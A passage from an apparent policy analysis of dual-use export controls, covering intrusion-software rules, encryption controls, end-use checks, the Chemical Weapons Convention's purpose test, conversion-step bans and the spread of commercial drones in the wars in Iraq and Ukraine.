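The draft explicitly covered products for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its own network, as well as proprietary research on how to exploit computers. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so a professor might have needed a licence to discuss controlled research with a foreign graduate student.

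The bureau received almost 300 comments. Google predicted that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, according to iTnews' *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal*. The EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement with much less restrictive rules.

A security researcher at Dartmouth College gave some of the most specific examples of defensive work that the rule would catch because it generates, delivers or communicates with intrusion software (Bratus, 2015). Antivirus companies run captured malware inside a sandbox, a sealed environment built to communicate with it safely. Cisco had released a tool that broke into TeslaCrypt, a program that locks people's files for ransom, and recovered the key. Other researchers were building software that automatically generates attacks on a program so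 its maker can see which flaws are dangerous.

Officials replied that the rule would not control samples or information about a flaw and its causes. It would control the information needed to make an attack reliable enough to defeat a computer's protections. Bratus objected that software companies most needed this research, since they give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block. Researchers also explain to each other how an attack works and share the tools for reproducing it, so an exemption for samples would protect only a small part of what they exchange.

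The exemption for published material didn't solve this. Bratus's group had studied the security of electricity-grid devices under confidentiality agreements that the manufacturers required for access. Conference speakers also teach paid courses whose materials they don't publish. The exemption also created a bad incentive. A researcher who found a way to exploit a flaw could publish it without a licence, but might need one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately so that it could fix the flaw before it became public.

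### The drafting error

The drafters wanted to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's purpose. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Bratus argues that the phrase "standard execution path" made this impossible. A computer carries out whatever instructions it receives, and nothing in the code marks one path as standard. The only standard is what the programmers intended, so the definition in effect covers anything that makes a program do something they didn't intend.

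The "specially designed" tests also rely on intent, so that reliance alone doesn't make the 2013 definition unworkable. The bigger problem is that defenders also make programs do things their developers didn't intend. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) cites Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts running programs so that engineers can monitor or repair them, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering how Windows ran. Such products differ from spyware mainly because the computer's owner has agreed to them, and the 2013 definition made no general distinction between authorised and unauthorised use.

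Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning programs that send out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user. This is closer to what worried the campaigners. But it would miss software that destroys data without sending any, and it could catch ordinary phone apps that pass on a user's location without clearly naming every recipient.

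### The repair of 2017 and the American rule of 2021

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft. Google (2015) had argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix the scope of the control, and the United States went back to ask them for narrower wording. It failed in December 2016 but succeeded a year later, with security specialists advising its delegation.

The members made three main changes. They narrowed the references to operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They excluded software that only delivers basic updates authorized by the system's owner or administrator. And they exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which roughly mean working with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*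 (2017), Virus Bulletin welcomed the changes, having feared that the old text would stop researchers from sharing the tools that criminals use to direct networks of hijacked computers.

The United States adopted the revised control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. Listed items still need a licence for export to nearly every country, but a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes this requirement for most sales. The table shows how the exception applies to a listed hacking tool.

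| Customer | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Private security firm in Japan | Yes |
| American company's subsidiary in China | Yes |
| Private security firm in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Chinese government agency, or someone acting for it | No |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

Banks, insurers and civil medical institutions get the same favourable treatment as American subsidiaries. Whoever the customer is, the exception does not apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. This condition separates authorised from unauthorised use, which the 2013 definition did not do. The rule does not cover published software and technology.

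The bureau predicted 170 extra licence applications a year, about 50 of them for the newly listed tools and know-how, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. Even ten times as many applications would be far fewer than Google predicted in 2015 for itself alone.

The final version of the new rule, in the Federal Register (2022), records only 12 comments. Some researchers still found the exemptions too narrow, because they often share information about attacks without having a particular flaw to fix. Another commenter complained that companies would have to check whether freelance bug hunters worked for a foreign government. Officials changed neither provision. They argued that much of the information the researchers meant had never been controlled, and that the check on government ties was necessary.

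The new US export controls did close one loophole. A seller could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under the older exception for encryption products, which had no ban on unauthorised use. Another gap may remain. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities* notes that intrusion software stays uncontrolled even if it can also generate or deliver other intrusion software. A vendor might therefore try to build the controlled functions into the malware itself.

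The fix seems to have mostly worked for researchers, although it added exceptions and left the faulty definition in place. It is much less clear that the control has protected dissidents. The EU added intrusion software to its own control list in 2015, and Hinck describes continuing revelations in the following years about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

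### Encryption, from munition to ordinary product

American officials had already had a longer dispute over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Bratus and colleagues recall the federal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP. The investigation lasted from 1993 to 1996 and ended without charges.

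Companies could sell mass-market products abroad fairly easily only if the encryption keys were short, typically 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A computer that tries a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and about 10²² years for 128. The 40-bit limit was a capability threshold and, like the Allies' limits on German aircraft, was set close to what the technology of the time could do. Faster computers soon made the permitted products almost useless for protecting anything valuable.

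Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method and wanted to publish it with its source code. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued to challenge the controls on publication. At the time, anyone could export source code printed in a book, but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence.

In *Bernstein*, a federal district court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. The case ended in 2003 without a binding appeal ruling, so it protects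 published code less than its reputation suggests.

New rules in January 2000 let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Authors could put source code online if they notified the government. Since 2021 they have had to do so only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, roughly meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Some commercial products still require an official classification or a yearly report.

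The lawsuits were only one reason for the change. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it while American ones could not. Hardly anyone wanted the government's proposed compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption with a built-in way for officials to read the data.

The best defence of the old controls is that they could be useful without stopping everyone. A determined foreign government could get strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with their software. Many American companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one everywhere. The controls probably kept a lot of foreign communications readable to American intelligence for several extra years. Outsiders can't measure the benefit, because the evidence is secret. Some of the harm became visible in 2015, when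 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s and that attackers could force modern browsers to use them.

### Choices for the drafter

A control on a finished program is simple to state, but it hampers defenders who need copies to protect against the program. Controlling the tools that make or deliver the program avoids this problem only if defenders don't need those tools too. This approach works reasonably well for commercial spyware, because few companies sell the specialised servers and consoles used to deliver it. It is a poor fit for know-how, since an explanation of how to attack a program also shows defenders what to fix.

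An exemption for publication does little to weaken controls on weapons that become useless once exposed. If a spyware company published its product to escape licensing, antivirus firms could study it and block it. A good encryption method, however, remains secure when everyone knows how it works, and a foreign army can use it as well as a bank can. For software of that kind, the exemption gives up most of the control, and export rules on AI model weights face the same difficulty. Without the exemption, a government must license publication itself, which in the United States invites a legal challenge like Bernstein's.

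An exemption for research can depend on the purpose of the work or on who receives it. A test based on purpose is fairer to students and freelancers, but a purpose is easy to claim and hard to check. A recipient's identity is easier to verify, though a list of trusted institutions leaves out many of the people who find flaws. The 2021 rule uses both criteria. Information exchanged to fix a flaw is exempt whoever receives it, even a Chinese government agency, but sending the same agency a working tool generally requires a licence. This is sensible because a manufacturer needs the information to repair its product, but often doesn't need a finished tool for breaking in.

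## Controlling the recipient, the use or the conversion step

The American rule of 2021 treats the same hacking tool differently depending on who receives it. Drafters can take this idea further by leaving a civilian product mostly uncontrolled and instead restricting who receives it, what people use it for, or the work that turns it into a weapon. Such rules allow much more harmless trade than a capability threshold does. But officials need facts they can't learn by examining the product, and many of those facts come from buyers who have reasons to lie.

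### What the buyer's government promises

Under the MTCR's Guidelines, the recipient's government must promise not to modify or copy an item without consent. It must also promise not to pass on the item, copies of it or designs derived from it. The second promise covers a country that buys a rocket motor, improves it and wants to sell the new version to a neighbour.

For Category I items, the MTCR also requires binding undertakings between the two governments, and the exporting government must take responsibility for "all steps necessary" to ensure that the recipient uses the item only as stated. This duty is strictly worded, but the Guidelines don't list the steps, so a government that wants the sale can decide that a letter is enough.

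Some end-use promises are easier to check because they specify a quantity. The MTCR Annex lets members treat certain Category I parts as Category II if they export them with end-use statements and "quantity limits" that fit the civilian use. Examples are small satellite engines and guidance sets designed for manned aircraft. Members can also export controlled jet engines in the quantities an aircraft operator needs as spares. An official can tell from the order form that 200 spare engines are too many for the owner of ten business jets.

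The buyer's promise about the trucks that China sold to North Korea had no such check. A panel of experts obtained the buyer's certificate, in which a trading company under the Forestry Ministry stated on 5 November 2010 that the six vehicles were for transporting timber (United Nations, 2013). The panel established what had happened to them only after North Korea paraded its missiles. Analysts compared images of the parade with the manufacturer's advertising and found that the cabs, fenders, exhausts, fuel tanks and tyres matched exactly.

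In 2013 the Security Council urged governments to rely less on such certificates. Resolution 2094 calls on them to refuse North Korea any item they determine could contribute to its nuclear or missile programmes, even if North Korea gives official assurances. In April 2017 other Chinese-made trucks carried submarine-launched missiles in a parade in Pyongyang, according to Shephard Media's *UN reports on North Korea challenges*. The trucks may have arrived before 2013, so the parade doesn't show that the stricter rule failed.

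### Checking after delivery

In a post-shipment check, an official visits the buyer to see whether the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be. The licence conditions largely determine how much the official can verify, as a 1994 American sale to China shows.

McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, was closing an Ohio plant that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. It wanted to sell the plant's machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for military and civil aviation. CATIC said it would use them to make parts for 40 airliners at a new machining centre in Beijing. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, records that the centre didn't yet exist and that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tools exceeded what 40 airliners required. The Commerce Department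 considered the risk low, partly because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the centre for at least four years.

The department approved the sale that September on the condition that CATIC use the tools only for the airliners and store them in one place until the centre was ready. Two months later the partners halved the number of airliners they would build in China, which also halved the need for the tools. By April 1995 six of the tools were at a factory in Nanchang that made fighters and cruise missiles as well as civilian products. The US government learned this from McDonnell Douglas.

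The storage condition made the breach easy to prove, because it was enough to show that the machines were in Nanchang, not that they had made a missile part. Officials were slower to respond, taking six weeks to suspend the licences for four tools that hadn't yet shipped and six months to open a formal investigation. GAO found that CATIC moved the diverted tools to a civilian plant in Shanghai before anyone misused them. CATIC probably cooperated because it still wanted the airliner programme, which was reportedly worth about $1 billion, compared with about $5 million for the tools. FreightWaves' *DOJ Indicts McDonnell Douglas, CATIC for Illegal Exports to China* reports that prosecutors later brought a 16-count indictment against both companies. McDonnell Douglas settled in 2001 with a civil penalty of $2.12 million.

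Devices built into a machine can also do some of the checking. According to American Machinist's *We told you so*, studies of American export controls recommended anti-tampering devices for machine tools bound for China. Some manufacturers now fit sensors that lock a machine if someone moves it, and it stays locked until the manufacturer unlocks it.

Inspections need the host government's permission. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a timetable for responding when a foreign government blocks one. After 60 days the department starts putting the company on a list of unverified buyers, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days it starts moving the company to its main blacklist. The rule is sensible because a government could otherwise block inspections without consequence.

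### Selling the launch and keeping the rocket

Chow recommended selling launches instead of launch technology, because a customer who wants a satellite in orbit doesn't need to own a rocket.

Suppliers sometimes need an incentive to sell finished products rather than the technology to make them. In September 1993 the United States and Russia signed the *MoA on Launch Services Trade* (1993), which allowed Russian companies to sell launches to international customers within quantity limits. Around the same time, under American pressure, Russia dropped plans to transfer upper-stage rocket engine technology to India and sold it finished engines instead. India then developed its own engine, which first worked in flight in 2014. The bargain seems to have slowed India down, while giving Western launch companies more competition.

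The customer has to trust the launch company, which can refuse a launch, raise the price or examine the satellite. When the European Union bought American launches for its Galileo navigation satellites, it negotiated a separate agreement on security procedures, published on EUR-Lex. A country that wants to launch spy satellites during a crisis is unlikely to accept this dependence, so launch services will mainly satisfy civilian customers.

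Technology can leak in the other direction too. From 1988 the United States let China launch American-made satellites under an agreement meant to prevent transfers of missile technology. After several Chinese rockets failed, American satellite companies helped investigate. Two of them, Loral and Hughes, paid a total of $52 million for illegally passing missile technology to China, according to The Washington Times (2006). The risk is particularly high after a crash because the satellite maker and the rocket maker both want to find the fault.

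### The terms of a technology safeguards agreement

A technology safeguards agreement lets American rocket companies launch from another country without handing the rocket to the host. The agreement with Britain, in the UK Government's *Technology Safeguards associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* (2020), applies from the first technical discussions until the equipment returns to the United States. It had not entered into force when the government published it.

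The hardware arrives in sealed containers, which British officials may open only in agreed circumstances. The Americans supply a list of the contents and a written assurance that nothing unrelated is inside. British workers can help unload, but only under American supervision. The rocket then goes to a "segregated area" agreed by the two governments. Only people authorised by the United States may enter it. Americans issue the badges, control access 24 hours a day and may install cameras.

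American companies may not help British participants design, repair or operate the rocket unless the US government approves. Britain may not pass on any equipment or data without written consent. Only Americans may dismantle the support equipment after a launch, unless the US government authorises others. When a project ends, its remaining controlled equipment has to leave the country or be destroyed on site.

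The agreement is just as detailed about failures, perhaps because of what happened in China. American personnel can join the search for wreckage. The debris goes to a storage site with the same access rules as a segregated area, and British authorities can generally photograph it only with American observers present. Britain then returns it.

Under other terms, Britain may not spend the proceeds of these launches on rocket or drone programmes, though it may tax the launches and spend the revenue as it likes. It must also bar significant contributions of equipment, staff or money from countries outside the MTCR to essential parts of its launch sites and of foreign rockets launched there, unless both governments agree otherwise.

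If the United States decides that someone may have violated the terms, it can suspend or revoke the export licences. If it revokes them, Britain must help return the hardware. Because Americans have controlled the rocket throughout, a false promise by the host does much less damage than after an ordinary sale.

In exchange, the host gives up some control over its own territory. Brazil's Congress refused to approve a similar agreement signed in 2000, largely for that reason, and accepted a revised one only in 2019. Britain negotiated access for its own authorities to carry out their duties, under agreed procedures. Australia signed an agreement on 26 October 2023, according to the Parliament of Australia. Canada finished negotiating one in August 2024, but two years later SpaceQ found no public record of a signature. The method suits a rocket, which a small team prepares at one site, but not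 trucks, because a supplier could hardly send guards with every one.

### A chemical weapon by purpose and quantity

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the leading example of a rule based on use. It defines all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as fuelling rockets.

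Chlorine, which waterworks use to kill germs, shows how this works. Suppose a town uses 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and its waterworks adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre. It needs

10,000 × 2 g = 20 kg of chlorine a day.

A stock of one tonne lasts 50 days, which is an ordinary reserve. A stock of 50 tonnes would last almost seven years. That quantity isn't consistent with treating water unless the waterworks also supplies other towns or has another peaceful explanation. If the manager gives a single 50 kg cylinder to soldiers who plan to drop it on a village, that cylinder is a chemical weapon, even though it holds less than three days' supply and is chemically identical to the rest of the stock.

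In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is too common to include in the Convention's lists of chemicals, which mainly determine what members must declare and inspectors examine, but the Convention's general purpose criterion covers it anyway.

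The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the members added agents of that family to the lists only in 2020, but using one as a weapon had been illegal all along. A control list alone would not have covered these agents until the members updated it.

The weakness of a purpose test is that people can disagree about which purposes it permits. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. People disputed for years whether this was law enforcement. In 2021 the Convention's members voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such chemicals into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. Drafters who adopt a purpose test should therefore expect to keep defining the permitted purposes.

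Applying the test also takes a lot of information. An official has to know how much of a chemical a site makes, buys, uses and ships, so the Convention requires declarations and inspections to support the test.

### What an exporter must know

A catch-all control applies a similar test to exports. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation covers unlisted goods that are or may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles able to carry them. It also covers goods for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported weapons.

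An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have informed it of such a use. If they haven't, but the exporter is aware of one, it must tell them, and they decide whether it needs a licence. The exporter doesn't have to investigate every customer, and suspicion alone doesn't create a duty.

Member states can lower that bar to "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 that have done so, including Belgium for two of its regions. The 11 that haven't include Germany, France and the Netherlands. An Italian company with a suspicious order for unlisted pumps therefore needs a licence, while a German company with the same order may not. A dishonest buyer could exploit the difference.

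The American rule for missiles, section 744.3 of the export regulations, requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will go into a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, such as Iran or Pakistan. As in the American design test, deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that its product is going into a rocket in one of those countries but can't find out the range. The EU provision has no equivalent, so an exporter has less to gain from a vague answer under the American rule.

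American officials can also tell a company, by letter or telephone, that a particular export needs a licence. They must confirm a telephone notice in writing within two working days. This lets them act on secret intelligence about a buyer without publishing it. For exporters who have received no notice, the Commerce Department publishes warning signs, such as a buyer whose business has no need for the product or who turns down routine installation and training.

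### How often do catch-all controls work?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often these controls stop a diversion. The nearest European data are in the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), which reports 487 refusals in 2024 against 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Most of that total consists of exports under general authorisations, which officials don't review one by one, so the comparison makes refusals look rarer than they are. Officials issued 18,549 individual licences, and if nearly all the refusals concerned applications for these, they refused about 2.6% of those applications.

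The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) attributes all 487 refusals to security risks from the end use. But the totals don't separate unlisted goods, which the catch-all covers, from listed ones. A refusal also doesn't show that the buyer would have made a weapon or that the buyer failed to find another supplier.

Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. Member states reported 270 infringements of the export rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. The increases might reflect more cheating or more effective investigation. A company that turns away a suspicious customer may leave no record, and a successful diversion becomes known only if someone finds the item, as investigators have with Western parts in Russian drones.

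The control works better when the exporter deals directly with the final user. If the goods pass through three traders, the exporter may know nothing about the last one.

### The software that replaces a pilot

Rules on the conversion step do not restrict the product or its ordinary users. In the MTCR, for example, members exempted manned aircraft in 1987, but an aircraft that flies without a crew can deliver a weapon much as a cruise missile does. A note to item 1.D.2 of the Annex therefore covers software for converting a manned aircraft into a drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. It covers programs "specially designed or modified" to connect the conversion equipment to the aircraft's systems, or to operate the aircraft without a crew.

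Because this software is in Category I, members presume that they will deny requests to export it, even though the MTCR doesn't restrict the aircraft. Trade in the software is much easier to police than trade in aircraft. Thousands of buyers have a good reason to want a transport plane, but until recently very few outside the armed forces wanted to fly one without a pilot. Officials can concentrate on those few. The Wassenaar Arrangement also controls equipment specially designed for such conversions, so a supplier can't avoid licensing by selling the hardware separately.

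The rule does not stop a country from writing its own conversion software. In April 2024 Ukraine attacked a factory more than 1,000 km inside Russia with a light aircraft it had converted into a drone. No conversion software had to cross a border, and the aircraft was too small to carry 500 kg anyway. If a supplier evades the rule, the only remedies are those in ordinary national export law, such as prosecution.

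A rule on conversion is precise only while civilians have little use for the converted product, and civilian demand is now making this rule less precise. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan cargo plane with nobody on board, as a step towards automated freight. A Caravan can carry well over 500 kg farther than 300 km, so software for flying it with nobody on board appears to fall under the note.

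### Guns on merchant ships

In the First World War, navies armed fast passenger liners within weeks. In September 1914 the British liner Carmania sank the German liner Cap Trafalgar in the South Atlantic. Both carried guns installed since the war began. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. A reserve of liners ready to be fitted with guns would have weakened those limits.

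Article XIV of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Government, 1924) prohibits preparing merchant ships in peacetime to be fitted with weapons that would turn them into warships, except that owners may strengthen decks to hold guns of up to 6 inches in calibre. This lengthens the conversion distance, because a country can't do the rest of the work in advance. The article doesn't limit a merchant ship's size or speed, or prohibit conversion once a war has begun.

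Such a rule is fairly easy to check. Gun mountings and ammunition stores are hard to hide on a passenger ship, and liners regularly call at foreign ports. Observers can look for these features without having to guess why a company wants a fast ship. The exception is harder to police because a deck built for a 6-inch gun may look much like one built for a heavier gun.

The treaty did almost nothing about evasion. It had no inspectors or penalties. Members had to report the names, dates and dimensions of replacement battleships and carriers, but nothing about merchant ships. A government that suspected a breach could complain or, eventually, leave. The successor treaty of 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, provided for exchanges of information on naval construction, but Japan didn't sign it.

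In the early 1930s Japan exploited a gap in the treaty's categories by building Taigei, a submarine support ship with a hull designed for quick conversion into an aircraft carrier. Article XIV covered merchant ships, so it didn't apply to Taigei, which belonged to the navy. Japan also subsidised two large liners for the same purpose, but started building them in 1939, after the treaty had expired. All three ships became carriers during the war.

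The 6-inch exception did less harm. Britain armed about 50 liners at the start of the Second World War, mostly with old guns of that size, and German warships easily sank two of the best known, Rawalpindi and Jervis Bay. The limit seems to have been well chosen, since it left merchant ships able to defend themselves but too weakly armed to fight warships.

### Information and broken promises

| Rule | What officials need to know | What happens after a false promise |
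|---|---|---|
| End-use assurance | Where the item is and what the recipient does with it | The supplier can stop parts, service and later sales, but rarely gets the item back |
| Technology safeguards agreement | Who has had access and whether everything has come home | The supplier revokes the licence and removes the hardware |
| General purpose criterion | The purpose, type and quantity of each stock | The stock is an illegal weapon, whatever its holder declared |
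| Catch-all control | What the exporter knew, or what officials had told it | A deceived exporter has usually broken no law, and the buyer may be out of reach |
| Ban on a conversion step | Whether someone has taken that step or exported the means to do so | The product stays legal, and the owner may have to undo physical changes |

A ban on a conversion step requires the least information if the step is visible and has no civilian use. A purpose test requires the most, because officials must understand the holder's whole business, but it is also the hardest to evade through a gap in the wording. Under the general purpose criterion, calling Taigei a support ship would have made no difference, because its legality would have depended on what Japan intended to do with it.

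Recipient controls depend mainly on what the supplier can still withhold. China had made no missile parts with the diverted machine tools when it moved them, and it risked losing an airliner programme. North Korea already had its trucks, so the seller had little left to threaten it with. A supplier that expects to rely on a buyer's promise should therefore hold back something the buyer will need later, such as spare parts or the next delivery, and set conditions whose breach would be visible in a single visit.

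## When the civilian product is cheap and widely sold: commercial drones

A camera drone costs about as much as a laptop, arrives ready to fly and works without further help from its maker, so the seller can withhold almost nothing the buyer needs after the sale. Shops have sold millions, and no government can monitor each one the way American staff would monitor a rocket at a British launch site.

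### How little has to change

A camera drone hovers steadily, works out its position from satellite signals and sends live video to someone several kilometres away. Film crews and roof inspectors buy it for these abilities, which an artillery spotter also needs. For scouting, the conversion distance is zero, because a soldier can fly the drone straight out of the box. A racing drone gives its pilot less help but is fast and agile, and someone who can steer one through a race gate can also steer it into a truck. It is called a first-person-view (FPV) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from its nose.

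An attack also requires an explosive, which the drone drops or carries into its target. In a peaceful country, the explosive is usually the hardest part to obtain, and ordinary criminal law already controls it, but an army has plenty. The remaining work takes hours or days and costs little. Practice flights look like a hobby, so outsiders may see nothing military before the first attack.

### Why the control lists miss small drones

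The MTCR's range and payload thresholds describe a vehicle for an early nuclear bomb, so small drones fall far below them. An FPV attack drone that carries 2 kg for 15 km has 1/250 of the payload and 1/20 of the range needed for Category I. Even Category II starts at a range of 300 km, except for drones with large spraying tanks.

The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional weapons, and its control list used to cover nearly all commercial drones, including some that resembled toys, according to *New U.S. Policy on Armed Drone Exports Steals the Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm Kelley Drye. The members narrowed the entry in December 2014. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), it now covers only drones that are designed to fly beyond the operator's sight and can stay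 up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h). The members also dropped remote-control parts from the list, partly because those for small drones were very hard to tell apart from the handsets of model aircraft.

| Drone or rule | Time in the air | Range | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical FPV attack drone | 10-20 minutes | 10-20 km | 1-3 kg |
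| DJI Mavic 3 camera drone | Up to 46 minutes | Up to 30 km | Its own camera |
| Wassenaar limit from 2014 | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with the gust test | No limit | No limit |
| MTCR Category II | No limit | 300 km | No limit |
| MTCR Category I | No limit | 300 km | 500 kg |

The Mavic 3, which both armies in Ukraine have used heavily for scouting, is much closer to the Wassenaar limit than an FPV drone. Its maker, the Chinese company DJI, rates it for flights of up to 46 minutes, so its status depends on the gust test. The rated wind speed is 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h), about 3 km/h below the control threshold, although a soldier can fly it in stronger wind than the manual recommends.

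The 2014 decision was defensible, even though armed groups were dropping explosives from camera drones two years later. DJI was already the leading manufacturer, and China doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a strict list would mainly have burdened DJI's American and European competitors. Recent American figures also suggest that the list affected little trade. In January 2026 the United States ended licence requirements for exports of drones in the 30-minute to one-hour band to most Wassenaar members, and eased the rules on some cargo and spraying drones for close partners. Officials expected these changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year, according to the Federal Register (2026).

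### From Mosul to ten million drones a year

In October 2016 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down a small Islamic State drone and took it away to examine it. A bomb inside it exploded and killed two of them. Within months the group was dropping small explosives from camera drones on the troops advancing into Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, later recalled a 24-hour period when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. American fighter aircraft controlled the sky above the drones but could do little against them.

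Don Rassler, a terrorism researcher at the US military academy at West Point, traced the group's supplies to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The group bought mostly ordinary hobby equipment. A shop has no reason to be suspicious of an order for a few quadcopters, so a catch-all control would rarely have applied.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned this improvisation into an industry. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes three stages: emergency imports in 2022, local prototypes in 2023, and domestic assembly from imported parts after that. OSW, a Polish research centre, counted 107 newly registered drone businesses in the first four months of 2025.

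In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ten million a year is about 27,000 a day. Procurement has also grown. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the defense ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline's 370% rise in production is wrong, because the figure measures deliveries and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%.

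Ukrainian workshops now build most of these drones as weapons rather than converting civilian ones, using motors, circuit boards and cameras that also go into racing and camera drones. A rule on finished civilian drones therefore misses most of them, and the parts have become more important to control. According to FDD (2025), a Washington research organisation, 97% of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value came from China in the first year of the war, and still nearly 89% in the first half of 2024.

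### What the manufacturers tried

Geofencing is software that compares a drone's position with a map and stops the drone from flying in forbidden areas. In early 2017 DJI marked nearly all of Iraq and Syria as forbidden. This built a control on use into the product, much like the sensors that lock a machine tool when someone moves it. But a drone's owner can skip the update, alter the software or buy another brand, and Islamic State had a strong incentive to do so. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many flights the geofencing prevented.

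Geofencing also can't block one army's drones without blocking the same company's drones flown by another army in the same area. In March 2022 Ukraine's government asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using DJI drones. The company replied that it could geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally asked, but that this would stop Ukraine's DJI drones too. The following month it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept buying its drones through resellers and volunteers elsewhere. By January 2025 DJI had replaced most of its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Geofencing helps keep careless hobbyists away from airports, but it has done little to stop people who intend to attack.

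Supply can still fail when a manufacturer changes its plans. RBC-Ukraine describes a shortage of Mavics at the front in 2025, after DJI stopped making the Mavic 3 series that spring. Zelensky offered another explanation in May, saying that China had stopped selling the drones to Ukraine and other European countries but still sold them to Russia. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about the effects of manufacturers' sales bans, since the end of production and Chinese policy may both have contributed.

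### Sanctions on ordinary parts

Western governments took a different approach with Russia. Investigators dismantled captured drones and missiles, and the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan used the results to agree on a list of "common high priority" goods. Its 50 customs codes cover goods such as microchips, navigation receivers and bearings, many of which are too ordinary for the traditional control lists. Banks, shippers and customs officers can use the list to identify shipments that need closer checks, even when the buyer is a trading firm in a third country.

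Bank of Finland researchers have measured part of the sanctions' effect. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices Russia paid for export-controlled goods from China rose by 87%, while other countries paid 9% more for similar goods. The value of Chinese bearing sales to Russia rose by 76%, although the quantity fell by 13%. So the sanctions acted mostly like a heavy tax. Russia could afford it, and its drone production kept growing, but it had less money to spend on other things.

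### China's controls, 2023 to 2025

China is better placed than any other country to restrict this trade. It produces up to 80% of the world's commercial drones, according to an estimate quoted by Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and put temporary controls on some consumer drones. A year later it lifted the temporary controls and extended the controls on parts, including infrared cameras. Both sets of rules also banned exporters from shipping any civilian drone not on the control list if they knew it was for military use.

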